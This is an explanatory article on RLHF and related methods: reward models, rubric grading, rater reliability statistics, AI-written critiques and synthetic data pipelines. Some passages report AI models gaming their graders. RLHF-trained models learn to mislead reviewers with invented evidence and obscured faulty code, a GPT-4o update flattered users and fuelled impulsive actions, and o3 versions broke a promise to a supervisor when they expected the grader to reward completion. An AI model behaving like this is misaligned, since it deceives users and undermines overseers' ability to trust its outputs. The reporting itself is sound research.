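The reward model learns from individual votes, not from the figure 0.94. Each vote pushes the difference towards the rater's choice by 1 minus the probability that the model gave to that choice, so the push is stronger when the model gave the choice a lower probability. Suppose 100 people vote on the pair, 72 for A and 28 for B. Once the difference reaches 0.94, each vote for A pushes it up by 0.28 and each vote for B pushes it down by 0.72. Both sides add up to 20.16, so the difference stays where it is. In practice, often only one person votes on each pair, and the model has to learn the balance from many similar pairs.

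The difference of 0.94 could have arisen in different ways. A may be slightly better, with every rater a little unsure, or A may suit beginners, who made up 72% of the raters, while B suits experts. The votes and the reward are the same in both cases, so a developer who trains on that reward will push the model towards answers like A for everybody, including experts. In the second case, hiring equal numbers of beginners and experts would have produced an even vote and a difference of zero.

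A developer who keeps only the majority's choice loses even more information, because a vote of 72 to 28 then looks the same as a unanimous one. With no minority votes to limit it, the difference between the two responses' scores keeps growing during training until other data or the end of the run stops it. Storing every vote avoids this, and recording who cast each one lets the developer look for groups with different needs.

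A single reward also puts answers in one order, but raters as a group may have no consistent order. Suppose a third of them rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No set of rewards can reproduce all three majority preferences. Although every rater has a clear favourite, the closest fit gives all three answers the same reward and predicts an even split on every pair.

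RLHF is still used in training. NVIDIA used it alongside verifiable rewards for its larger Nemotron 3.5 model, Super, but not for the smaller one, Lightning, according to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026).

If a reward model gives only a single score, it is hard to notice when it has learned to favour length or a confident tone. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 difficult pairs of answers, in many of which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. On these pairs, three single-score reward models chose the human-preferred answer 47% to 50% of the time, no better than chance.

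### Scoring two answers with a rubric

A rubric makes the reasons for a score visible. Suppose a user writes, "Plan a two-hour walking tour of the old town for my grandparents." As Zhang and colleagues point out, a walking tour for elderly people needs rest breaks and an accessible route even if the user mentions neither. A person might write these four criteria, the last of which carries a penalty:

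| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole route avoids stairs | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| The plan includes places to sit and rest | 3 | Yes | No |
| The tour fits into two hours | 2 | No | Yes |
| The plan includes a café that does not exist | −4 | Yes | No |
| Score | | (5 + 3 − 4) / 10 = 0.4 | (5 + 2) / 10 = 0.7 |

Following *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025), each score is the sum of the weights of all the criteria an answer meets, divided by the total of the positive weights. B wins, but without the last criterion A would win by 0.8 to 0.7, and with a penalty of 1 instead of 4 they would tie. Whoever chooses the weights decides how much an invented café matters compared with a missing bench.

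People have to write the rubric only once. During training, the model writes a group of answers to the prompt. A second model, the grader, receives the prompt, an answer and the rubric, and checks whether the answer meets each criterion. A program then calculates the score. The training algorithm makes the model more likely to write answers like those that scored above the group's average. If A and B were the whole group, the average would be 0.55, so the model would learn to write more like B. A criterion that every answer in the group meets doesn't affect what the model learns, because it raises all the scores equally.

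Rezaei and colleagues, most of them at Scale AI, used this method with 3,364 training prompts. People had written 49,082 criteria for these prompts, about 10 for each everyday prompt and 18 for each scientific one. To choose a grader, the researchers had people apply the rubrics to several answers for each of 1,000 prompts, then compared various models' decisions with the people's. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect match, the models averaged 0.81 for everyday prompts and 0.77 for scientific ones. Even when an expert writes the rubric, a model decides whether each answer meets the criteria, and it is sometimes wrong.

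A rubric also rewards only what its writer thought of. In one example from Rezaei and colleagues, a rubric for a question about detecting carbon dioxide awards nine points for mentioning that limewater turns milky, and an answer that adds an irrelevant fact about solubility still gets full marks. Models in training have also learned to praise their own answers, because a grader may believe a claim that the advice is highly relevant.

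HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025 to test models' medical answers, uses rubrics written by physicians. OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries, according to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). The benchmark contains 5,000 health conversations on seven themes, and its rubrics cover five aspects of quality.

Each conversation has its own rubric, which makes the grader's job easier. Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, illustrate this with two criteria. A grader checking that an answer includes "all relevant clinical facts" has to know what those facts are, but has much less to work out when checking that it gives the acetaminophen dose for someone who weighs 50 kg. But experts have to write new criteria for every question, so developers have tried using models to write them.

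### Can models write the rubrics?

Models do much worse than people at writing rubrics for the difficult pairs of answers in RubricBench. Two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria for each prompt without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. Zhang and colleagues then asked seven models to pick the better answer in each pair. GPT-5.1 agreed with people 51.5% of the time without a rubric, 54.6% with its own rubric, and 82.9% with the human one. Replacing the models' own rubrics with human ones raised agreement by 22 to 28 percentage points across the seven models.

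In one case, a user wanted Java code to translate every possible query from SQL, a database language, into the form used by MongoDB, a database system. This is unrealistic, and the human-written rubric required an answer to say so and to state which queries it covered. The model's rubric required particular programming tools and full coverage, so an answer that falsely claimed to handle everything scored higher than one that was honest about its limits.

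Having a model write more rubrics did not help. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with four rubrics of its own and 46.8% with 32. But Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.4% with two human-written criteria per prompt and 85.3% with eight. A developer who can't afford complete expert rubrics may still benefit from paying for two or three human-written criteria on each difficult prompt.

The gap is probably smaller on ordinary requests, because Zhang and colleagues selected pairs that tend to mislead judges. People also supplied the verdicts that counted as correct, which favours criteria based on what people value. Even with human rubrics, the best judge got about 15% of the pairs wrong, and judges sometimes chose an answer after noting that it failed an essential criterion.

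Rezaei and colleagues tested this more directly by training copies of a small model on the same prompts, with rubrics written either by people or by OpenAI's o3-mini. Human rubrics produced better results on seven of nine measures. On AlpacaEval, a public test in which a model judges answers against those of a reference model, the copy trained on human rubrics won 46.4% of comparisons and the copy trained on o3-mini's rubrics won 39.5%.

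That advantage disappears when AlpacaEval corrects for answer length, which leaves 28.0% for human rubrics and 28.2% for synthetic ones, so longer answers may explain the difference on this test. Four of the seven wins came from the researchers' own test questions, which they graded with human-written rubrics or an LLM judge. Scale AI also has a commercial interest in the result, and o3-mini is well behind current models.

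Skalnes and colleagues used newer models in October 2026 and found that the value of a model-written rubric depends on what a developer does with it. They took 105 HealthBench questions, with answers by GPT-5.6 Terra, and had three other models write rubrics for the questions. Terra then edited each answer as little as possible to meet every criterion in a model-written rubric. The researchers counted how many of the physicians' criteria the answer failed before the edit but met afterward, and subtracted any that it newly failed. If an answer had failed four of these criteria and the edit fixed one without breaking others, the improvement would be 25%.

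When Terra edited answers to meet the rubrics written by Qwen3.8-27B, their scores on the physicians' rubrics did not improve, and when it used those written by Claude Opus 5, scores improved slightly. Answers edited to fail the model-written rubrics also scored substantially worse on the physicians' rubrics. A developer could therefore use a model-written rubric to detect falling quality, but might gain little by training a model to satisfy it. The experiment covered only one field and one answering model. It also edited finished answers rather than training a model, and a model trained on the same rubric might improve more.

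Better methods of writing synthetic rubrics seem to help in training. Rubricon, a system from the data vendor Handshake AI, has a model write several rubrics and keeps the one that best separates good answers from bad. It then adds missing criteria and removes shallow ones. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small model trained with the resulting rubrics performed 4.5% better on HealthBench than one trained with rubrics from the strongest rival method. The test compared only synthetic rubrics, so it does not show how close Rubricon's rubrics come to those written by physicians.

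Human-curated rubrics don't always produce better results than model-written ones. *Writer-R1* (2026) compared the two by giving writing models feedback based on each and having a model score the revised texts. With DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as the writer, a small model's criteria led to a score of 0.864, against 0.838 for the human ones. With LongCat-Flash-Chat, the human criteria did better. The differences are modest and depend on a model's judgement of the writing.

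A general list of criteria written by a person can also be less useful than a specific one written by a model. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) found that human-written general criteria predicted which of two research reports people preferred little better than chance. Rubrics that a model wrote for each query did better, and the best versions were about 65% accurate. But the researchers had trained that model on human preferences, so people still influenced the criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) also found that one fixed list for every prompt worked worse than rubrics written for each prompt. Model-written rubrics were more accurate when the model could consult a reference answer.

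A model writing a rubric often lacks information about the task's purpose. In one set of student answers that *Rubric Spans are Label Representations* (2026) examined, the human rubrics focused on how many scientific questions a student had asked and whether they varied, while the model's rubrics emphasised depth of understanding. Depth is sensible to grade, but the exercise was not meant to measure it. Good examples can supply some of this context. In *RubricRAG* (2026), models wrote rubrics closest to the human ones when they could see rubrics for similar questions or had trained on human rubrics.

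People can also revise a rubric drafted by a model instead of writing one from scratch. *RUBAS* (2026) compared rubrics for 200 training tasks on AI agent safety and found that the human-revised versions were generally stricter than the models' own. Revision mainly corrected criteria that were too lenient or vague. A reviewer with limited time could therefore look first for criteria that a bad answer would also pass.

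Models can find gaps in human rubrics. During training, Rezaei and colleagues had o3-mini compare answers from the current version of the model being trained with answers from an earlier version. It turned any important differences that the human rubric had missed into new criteria. With these additions, the win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 46.4% to 55.0%, or from 28.0% to 30.4% after correcting for length.

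## Measuring whether ratings can be trusted

A reward model trained on careless or mistaken ratings will reproduce the mistakes, and a developer can rarely spot a bad rating by reading it. Most checks therefore compare the rating with something else, such as a known answer, the same rater's earlier choice or another person's opinion.

### Test questions and repeated items

A test question is an item whose answer the developer already knows, hidden among ordinary work. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked crowdworkers to label the themes in quotations from community discussions, such as why people in New York had or hadn't been vaccinated. They mixed two test questions into each worker's batch of 20. Themes have no answer key, so the researchers first gave some quotations to at least 15 people and used the labels nearly everyone agreed on as the correct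 answers. Workers failed 11.6% of these questions.

Questions chosen this way are easy, so they identify people who aren't reading but not those who can handle difficult items. A developer can make harder questions by adding errors to good work. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each one, so the company knew what a reviewer should find. But inserted bugs tend to be more severe and harder to spot than a model's own, so a reviewer's score on them doesn't give the error rate on ordinary work.

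Two test questions are also a weak measure of one rater's accuracy. Someone who gets 90% of such questions right will still fail at least one of two about 19% of the time. Even after 50 questions, the estimate of that person's accuracy has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. A vendor should therefore combine results from many batches before dismissing anyone.

Repeated items test consistency. The rater sees the same pair of answers again a few days later, preferably in the opposite order. If the choice changes, the rater was guessing, has changed their standards or tends to pick whichever answer comes first.

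Models can repeat a judgement many times at little cost. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) had an LLM judge vote 32 times on every pair of answers, with the answers in random order. On average, 91.9% of its votes on helpfulness and 88.1% of its votes on summaries matched the majority for that pair. A judge that chose at random would score about 57%, because one answer usually gets a few more votes by luck. But a consistent judge isn't necessarily accurate, since one that always chose the longer answer would score 100%.

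### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

When several people rate the same items, a developer can measure how often they agree. Chang, Mao and Qi (2026), in *PADMÉ*, had two panels of three colleagues compare recorded conversations between customers and AI agents. Each panel judged 75 pairs on criteria such as friendliness. All three members agreed on 51% of the pairs, compared with the 25% expected if they had tossed coins. Any two members of a panel agreed on 56% to 81% of the pairs.

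Some of that agreement is luck. Cohen's kappa, a measure from 1960, removes the amount expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Chance agreement depends on how often each rater picks each option. If two raters both choose the first answer half the time, they will agree on 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 50% of items, even if neither reads the answers. If both choose it 90% of the time, they will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%.

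Banerjee and colleagues checked their ratings by comparing answers from models they had trained with reference answers. They give the agreement and kappa for each pair of raters, from which anyone can recover the chance agreement by rearranging the formula:

chance agreement = (observed agreement − κ) / (1 − κ)

For two people judging helpfulness, this is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 52%. For two LLM judges on the same task, it is (0.84 − 0.44) / (1 − 0.44), or about 71%.

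| Raters | Task | Agreement | Kappa | Chance agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | Helpfulness | 80% | 0.58 | 52% |
| Two people | Summaries | 60% | 0.21 | 49% |
| Two LLM judges | Helpfulness | 84% | 0.44 | 71% |
| Two LLM judges | Summaries | 66% | 0.30 | 51% |

The people's 80% agreement on helpfulness is a stronger result than the judges' 84%, because the judges would have agreed more often by chance. The people beat chance by 28 points out of a possible 48, while the judges beat it by 13 out of 29. The judges' chance agreement was 71%, which is the level expected if each judge favours the same side about 83% of the time. That side was probably the trained model's answer, since one of the trained models won as many as 88% of its helpfulness comparisons.

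The difference shows up in the less common verdict. The judges' figures are consistent with 100 comparisons in which each judge prefers the reference answer 17 times and both prefer it nine times, so when one judge picks the reference, the other agrees about half the time. The people's figures are consistent with 100 comparisons in which each person picks the less popular side 39 times and both pick it 29 times, so when one person picks that side, the other agrees about three-quarters of the time. A developer who wants to know when the trained model did worse than the reference would learn little from the judges' 84% agreement.

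The human figures are much less certain, however, because they come from two of the researchers, who rated only 50 comparisons per task. Their kappa of 0.58 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.35 to 0.8. The judges compared 2,048 answers from each of five models, and their kappa is an average over the five, so the recovered 71% is approximate. Kappa also tends to fall when one verdict is rare, even if the raters are just as careful. The judges and the people would have to rate the same items to establish that the judges are less reliable. One judge did rate the 50 helpfulness comparisons that the researchers rated, and it agreed with the two researchers on 72% and 76% of them.

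The 0.21 for summaries is worrying by itself, because two people who had designed the study and followed the same written instructions agreed on which summary was better only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

### Combining votes with the Dawid–Skene method

The simplest way to combine several ratings is to take the majority. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked crowdworkers whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini were factually accurate. Individual workers were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote of about five workers was right 80.6%.

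If five people who are each right 75.1% of the time made their mistakes independently, their majority would be right about 90% of the time. The actual gain was smaller, which means that many of the workers misjudged the same sentences.

Majority voting also gives a careless rater the same weight as a careful one. The Dawid–Skene method (1979) estimates how often each rater errs and gives more weight to the reliable ones, without needing any known answers. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes the method's two steps, which a program repeats until the estimates stop changing. In one step, it uses the current estimates of each rater's accuracy to calculate the probability that each possible verdict is correct for each item. In the other, it uses those probabilities to re-estimate the raters' accuracy.

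Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara each mark 100 answers as correct or incorrect, with this result:

| Votes | Number of answers |
|---|---|
| All three agree | 47 |
| Ben disagrees with Ana and Cara | 21 |
| Cara disagrees with Ana and Ben | 21 |
| Ana disagrees with Ben and Cara | 11 |

For simplicity, we can assume that half the answers are actually correct and that each rater recognises correct and incorrect ones equally well.

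1. The program starts by treating the majority as right. Ana matches it on 89 answers, and Ben and Cara match it on 79 each.
2. It then looks again at the 11 answers on which Ana stands alone. Her vote carries odds of 0.89 / 0.11, or about 8 to 1. Ben's and Cara's votes each carry odds of 0.79 / 0.21, and multiplying them gives about 14 to 1. The majority therefore still wins, but Ana has a 36% chance of being right.
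3. With these doubts included, the program estimates Ana's accuracy at 88% and the others' at 75%. That raises Ana's chance of being right when she stands alone to 46%, and one more round raises it to 50%.
4. The figures eventually settle at 95% for Ana and 70% for Ben and Cara. Ana's lone vote now carries odds of 19 to 1 against about 5.4 to 1, so she has a 78% chance of being right and the program overrules the majority.

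Ana agrees with each of the other raters on 68 answers, but they agree with each other on only 58. Independent mistakes make raters agree less often, so the rater who agrees most with the others is probably making the fewest mistakes.

The full method keeps a separate error rate for each kind of item, so it can identify a lenient rater, who approves nearly every good answer but also many bad ones. Some versions also account for each item's difficulty, so a mistake on an easy item counts more against the rater.

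When only two raters label an item and there are no known answers, their votes can't show which of them is wrong if they disagree. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) combined labels from two language models, but started the calculation with 400 labels from people. *VGGSounder* (2025), a set of labelled video clips, also used a trusted subset, in which every clip had five independent ratings. The researchers fixed those answers, measured each crowdworker's errors against them and used the method to estimate the rest. Test questions can therefore also provide a starting point for weighting the votes.

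### Carelessness and real disagreement

Dawid–Skene assumes that every item has one right answer. If Ben prefers blunt advice and most raters prefer gentle advice, the method will give Ben a low accuracy score, just as it would if he were clicking at random.

Other checks can usually distinguish a careless rater from one with unusual taste. A careless rater fails test questions, makes different choices when items are repeated, and disagrees with colleagues in no particular pattern, while a rater with unusual taste passes the test questions, makes the same choices again, and disagrees mainly about one kind of answer.

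Asking raters how sure they are also helps. Chang and colleagues recorded whether each rater was certain, leaning or guessing, and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for more than two raters. Alpha was 0.55 on the 41 pairs where all three raters felt certain and 0.27 on the other 109. This suggests that much of the disagreement came from hard pairs rather than from raters who weren't trying. But two of the raters disagreed on 10 of the 37 pairs where both felt certain, probably because they had different ideas of what the criterion meant or how an agent ought to behave.

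If a rater is careless, the developer should first check whether the deadlines allow careful work, then retrain or replace the rater and give the affected ratings less weight. If raters interpret an instruction differently, the developer should rewrite it. Neither remedy helps when raters understand the task but want different things from a chatbot. The developer then has to decide openly which users the model should suit, using the record of who gave each rating. Schroeder and colleagues give hate speech as a subject on which varied opinions are valuable in themselves. A vendor could raise its kappa by dismissing every rater who disagrees with the majority, but the ratings would then reflect the views of fewer kinds of people.

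### Errors that raters share

Agreement is good evidence that raters are right only if they make their mistakes independently. Suppose Ben and Cara secretly ask the same chatbot, as some contractors on OpenAI projects did, and copy its verdicts. If the chatbot is right 70% of the time and Ana is still right 95% of the time, Ben and Cara will agree on every answer, giving them a kappa of 1, and Ana will agree with them on 68%. From these votes, Dawid–Skene would estimate that Ben and Cara are always right and that Ana is right only 68% of the time.

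Raters can make the same errors even when none of them uses a chatbot. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were confident, flattering or long. If most raters have these weaknesses, the reward model will learn them, and a model in training can score higher by exploiting them.

Wen and colleagues tested whether this happens in ordinary RLHF. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and argue for their answers, and to write programs. For the passages, they tried two reward models, one based on people's judgements of similar arguments and one on general preferences about chatbot answers. They rewarded programs for passing two simple tests, which imitated how their reviewers checked code. They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program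 in Python to judge answers from before and after training, without telling them which were which. Readers had three minutes per question and students had ten.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
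| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely rose in any of these cases. After training with the judgements of similar arguments, readers misjudged which of two answers was correct 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

The trained models had become better at defending mistakes. In their answers about the passages, they invented more convincing evidence and stopped contradicting themselves. Their faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the reviewers wrote. Depending on the task, between 71% and 90% of the reviewers made more errors judging the trained models' answers than judging the earlier ones, so the result was not due to a few gullible people. Reviewers also spent as long on the new answers as on the old ones, or slightly longer, so laziness does not explain it either.

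Majority voting can make this kind of error worse, because when most people fall for a wrong answer, adding raters makes the verdict look firmer. Suppose every wrong answer has the same chance of convincing any one rater. If that chance is 41.0%, as it was before training, a majority of five raters would approve about 33% of wrong answers. If it is 65.1%, as it was after training, the majority would approve about 77%.

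The models were small and are now old, and the reviewers worked under short time limits, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current systems. When the researchers trained models on whether answers were actually correct instead, the models gave more correct answers and misled people far less often. The problem was therefore largely the reward, which measured what looked right to a hurried person.

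A similar problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT every week at the time. The company finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

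OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial but combined badly. One was a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes favour agreeable replies, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and the company did not publish an experiment isolating the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down reward.

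OpenAI's automated tests were generally positive, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it, but none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off". The company released the model anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

Testing the update on more users would probably not have helped, because user approval had helped cause the problem. A developer needs a separate test for the suspected fault. One simple test is to ask a model the same question twice, once with the user's mistaken opinion attached, and check whether the answer changes. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy to its launch process and promised to let testers' concerns block a release even when the metrics are good.

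A model may also learn to work out what its grader rewards. When the grader rewards what the developer wants, a model that aims to do the task well and one that aims only for a high score behave identically. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. The graders in this research are automated, but the same problem arises with human raters.

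To tell them apart, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI made two copies of each version and trained each on a different set of invented documents. One set said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other set reversed the two. The researchers then gave both copies a coding job they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

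The late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. What the model had learned about its grader therefore changed the rate by 78 percentage points late in training, but by only 16 early on. The trend also appeared on average across 14 coding tests, though its strength varied between tests.

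These results come from unfinished versions of one model and don't show how often a released chatbot behaves this way. They suggest that a known weakness in the grading does more harm as training goes on. If raters reward confidence, a model that is tracking its grader has an incentive to sound confident even when its information shows that the confidence is unwarranted.

### Giving raters AI-written critiques

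If people miss errors because the errors are subtle, a model that points them out might help. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained one, called CriticGPT, which reads a question and an answer and comments on the faults it finds. To create training data, contractors inserted bugs into code and then compared several critiques of it. They could easily tell which critiques had found a bug because they had put it there themselves. The rest of the training was ordinary RLHF.

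In OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than contractors paid to review code, but it also invented more problems. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. Those who edited CriticGPT's critiques wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, with fewer invented bugs than the model produced by itself. A second contractor preferred these assisted reviews to unassisted ones more than 60% of the time.

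The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a rater had already called "flawless", most of which was not code. When it reported a problem, they asked a person to review the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the person found a fault serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second person re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they lowered the rating that much in only 6% of cases.

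The comparison probably overstates the benefit, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, while the 6% is not limited to those answers. Some reviewers may also have accepted complaints they should have rejected, since OpenAI found that contractors sometimes made labelling mistakes after reading about invented bugs. McAleese and colleagues did not train a chatbot on the assisted ratings to see whether it improved. They warn that critiques could remove some human biases but introduce new ones that are more consistent, which could make RLHF work worse.

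Schroeder and colleagues measured how strongly people follow a model's suggestions. Without seeing GPT-4's choices, a majority of five crowdworkers agreed with only 40% of the themes it had picked out in the New York quotations. When other workers could see the choices, the majority agreed with 81% to 87% of them. The share that all five workers agreed with was 8% when they couldn't see the choices and 38% when the screen highlighted them in advance. Agreement rose even when workers were told that the suggestions came from an AI.

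The suggestions didn't save time, though workers felt more confident with them. Workers failed the test questions about as often with suggestions as without, so the test questions didn't reveal any problem. Someone who looked only at test scores and agreement would have thought the assisted labels were better.

The suggestions also raised GPT-4's own score. It scored 0.47 against labels from unassisted workers and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and mistaken labels. The themes have no certain answer, so we can't tell from the experiment which set of labels was more accurate. But a developer who tests a model against labels it influenced is partly comparing the model with itself.

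People vary in how much they defer to a model. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people who checked a model's readings of emissions tables had a weak tendency to leave its errors uncorrected, which saved them work. Those who were less fond of AI were more accurate, but this finding is tentative because more than half of the participants skipped the survey about their attitudes.

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind found with their Gemini sentences that how the help is presented matters a great deal. They built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It was right 87.7% of the time, more often than the crowdworkers' majority verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by the share of runs that gave the same verdict. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of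 the time, while the majority verdict of unaided workers was right 71.3% of the time.

The researchers therefore let people decide those 280 sentences and used the fact-checker for the rest. Overall accuracy rose to 89.3%, although people judged only about 15% of the material. The researchers picked the cut-off that worked best on these same sentences, so the gain might be slightly smaller on a new set.

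They then gave different groups of workers different parts of the fact-checker's output for the difficult sentences. Individual workers without help were right 69.3% of the time. Showing workers the search results and quoted evidence, without the model's reasoning or verdict, raised this to 73.3%. No other kind of help produced a clear improvement.

Workers who saw the reasoning and verdict were 84% to 86% accurate when the fact-checker was right, but when it was wrong they did significantly worse than people with no help, which cancelled the gain. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes this danger as raters being "spoon-fed" a persuasive answer until they always defer to it. Showing workers only the evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the fact-checker was right and did not lower it when the fact-checker was wrong. Overall accuracy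 reached 91.3% when some sentences were decided by a majority of several workers who had seen the evidence and the rest were left to the fact-checker.

The benefit didn't last. By a later round, practice had raised unaided workers' accuracy on the full set from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence no longer helped workers on the difficult sentences, and seeing the full output with its verdict and confidence made them less accurate. A developer who tests an assistant on new raters and then keeps using it for months may therefore get worse ratings.

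Having raters record their judgements before they see a model's label is a simple way to help protect those judgements from its influence. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), people labelled each text first, and an expert later reviewed their disagreements with the model. The model found things people had overlooked, such as a remark that a dish didn't look vegetarian, which the annotators should have labelled as a sign of a vegetarian speaker. Because the researchers had the first judgements, they could count such corrections and still measure agreement between people who had not seen the model's label.

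A developer can also include test questions on which the assistant's critique is wrong. A rater who corrects mistakes when the critique is right, but also accepts the wrong critiques, is deferring to the assistant instead of checking it.

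## Generating and filtering synthetic training data

Post-training a large model can take hundreds of thousands of examples. Most developers can't pay people to write and check that many carefully, so they have models generate most of the examples and filter them before training.

### How NVIDIA made the data for Nemotron-4 340B

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes such a pipeline in unusual detail. The model is now old, but later pipelines still use many of the same steps. Over 98% of its post-training data was synthetic, and people supplied only about 20,000 examples. The company worked in this order:

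1. Choose topics. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, listed broad topics and then subtopics for each. With some that people had collected, this gave about 3,000 topics.
2. Write prompts. Mixtral wrote questions and writing tasks about each topic. Its first attempts were usually very short, along the lines of "What is machine learning?", so the developers asked it to make them more specific. They also added a checkable instruction to some prompts, such as a requirement that the answer have three paragraphs.
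3. Simulate dialogues. A model played both the user and the assistant over three turns. The developers gave the simulated user a personality and cut its polite phrases to make it sound more like a real one. A reward model then scored each dialogue, and the developers used only those above a set score for SFT.
4. Collect several answers to each prompt. These came from various intermediate versions of Nemotron. To get harder comparisons, the developers took several answers from their best version alone.
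5. Choose a better and a worse answer. For mathematics problems with an answer key, a correct answer beat an incorrect one. A program checked instructions such as the number of paragraphs. For everything else, an LLM judge or a reward model made the choice.

The company also used prompts from real conversations with chatbots. To compare these with the synthetic prompts, it had Mixtral answer both kinds and scored the answers with its reward model. Answers to the synthetic prompts scored higher on average, which suggests that those prompts were easier than what real users type. Training data built only from synthetic prompts might therefore contain too few difficult requests.

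Mixtral generated the first round of data, which the developers used to train an early version of Nemotron. That version outperformed Mixtral, so the developers used it to generate the second round. Its advantage over Mixtral came partly from being built on a stronger pretrained model, and not only from the synthetic data.

### Why NVIDIA replaced its LLM judge

At first, NVIDIA gave an LLM judge the prompt and two answers and asked which was better. It then asked again with the answers swapped, and kept the pair only if the judge chose the same answer both times.

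It later switched to a reward model that it had trained on about 10,000 examples scored by people, because the reward model was much better at close comparisons. RewardBench, a public test of judges and reward models, has a category called Chat-Hard, in which the better and worse answers are difficult to tell apart. The LLM judge was right on 54% of these pairs, barely better than guessing, while the reward model was right on 87%. Close pairs are likely in synthetic preference data because the competing answers often come from similar models.

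Reward models don't always beat LLM judges. In the same category, NVIDIA lists 74% for one version of GPT-4 and 81% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, so a stronger judge would have narrowed the gap. On the misleading pairs in RubricBench, three single-score reward models did no better than chance. A developer has to test a judge or reward model on pairs like the ones it will actually rank.

Reward scores also measure how far apart two answers are in quality. The developers first trained Nemotron with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns directly from preference pairs without a separate reinforcement learning stage. DPO treats the worse answer as simply bad, so it can push a model away from answers nearly as good as the preferred one. The developers therefore added a method that accounts for the size of the gap. After one round of it, the share of test prompts whose instructions the model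 followed exactly rose from 61.7% to 78.2%, though that round also used nearly twice as many pairs.

### How pipelines differ in 2026

*LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of open Japanese models post-trained largely on text generated by another model, gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released under an open licence. The researchers ruled out Claude, Llama and OpenAI's proprietary models because their terms restrict, or might restrict, what developers may do with the output.

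LLM-jp-4 reasons before it answers, so gpt-oss-120b wrote both the reasoning and the answers for its training examples, at low, medium and high effort. A program then removed examples in the wrong format. gpt-oss-120b removed questions about the model itself, which the researchers covered separately, and rated the remaining examples from 1 to 5 on accuracy, fluency, detail, relevance and overall quality. The researchers kept only the examples that scored 5 on every criterion.

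Filtering removed more of some subjects than others. Depending on the effort level, 54% to 72% of 50,000 mathematics prompts still had a usable answer, compared with 74% to 85% of 30,000 chat prompts. A developer who wants a particular mix of subjects therefore has to set that mix after filtering.

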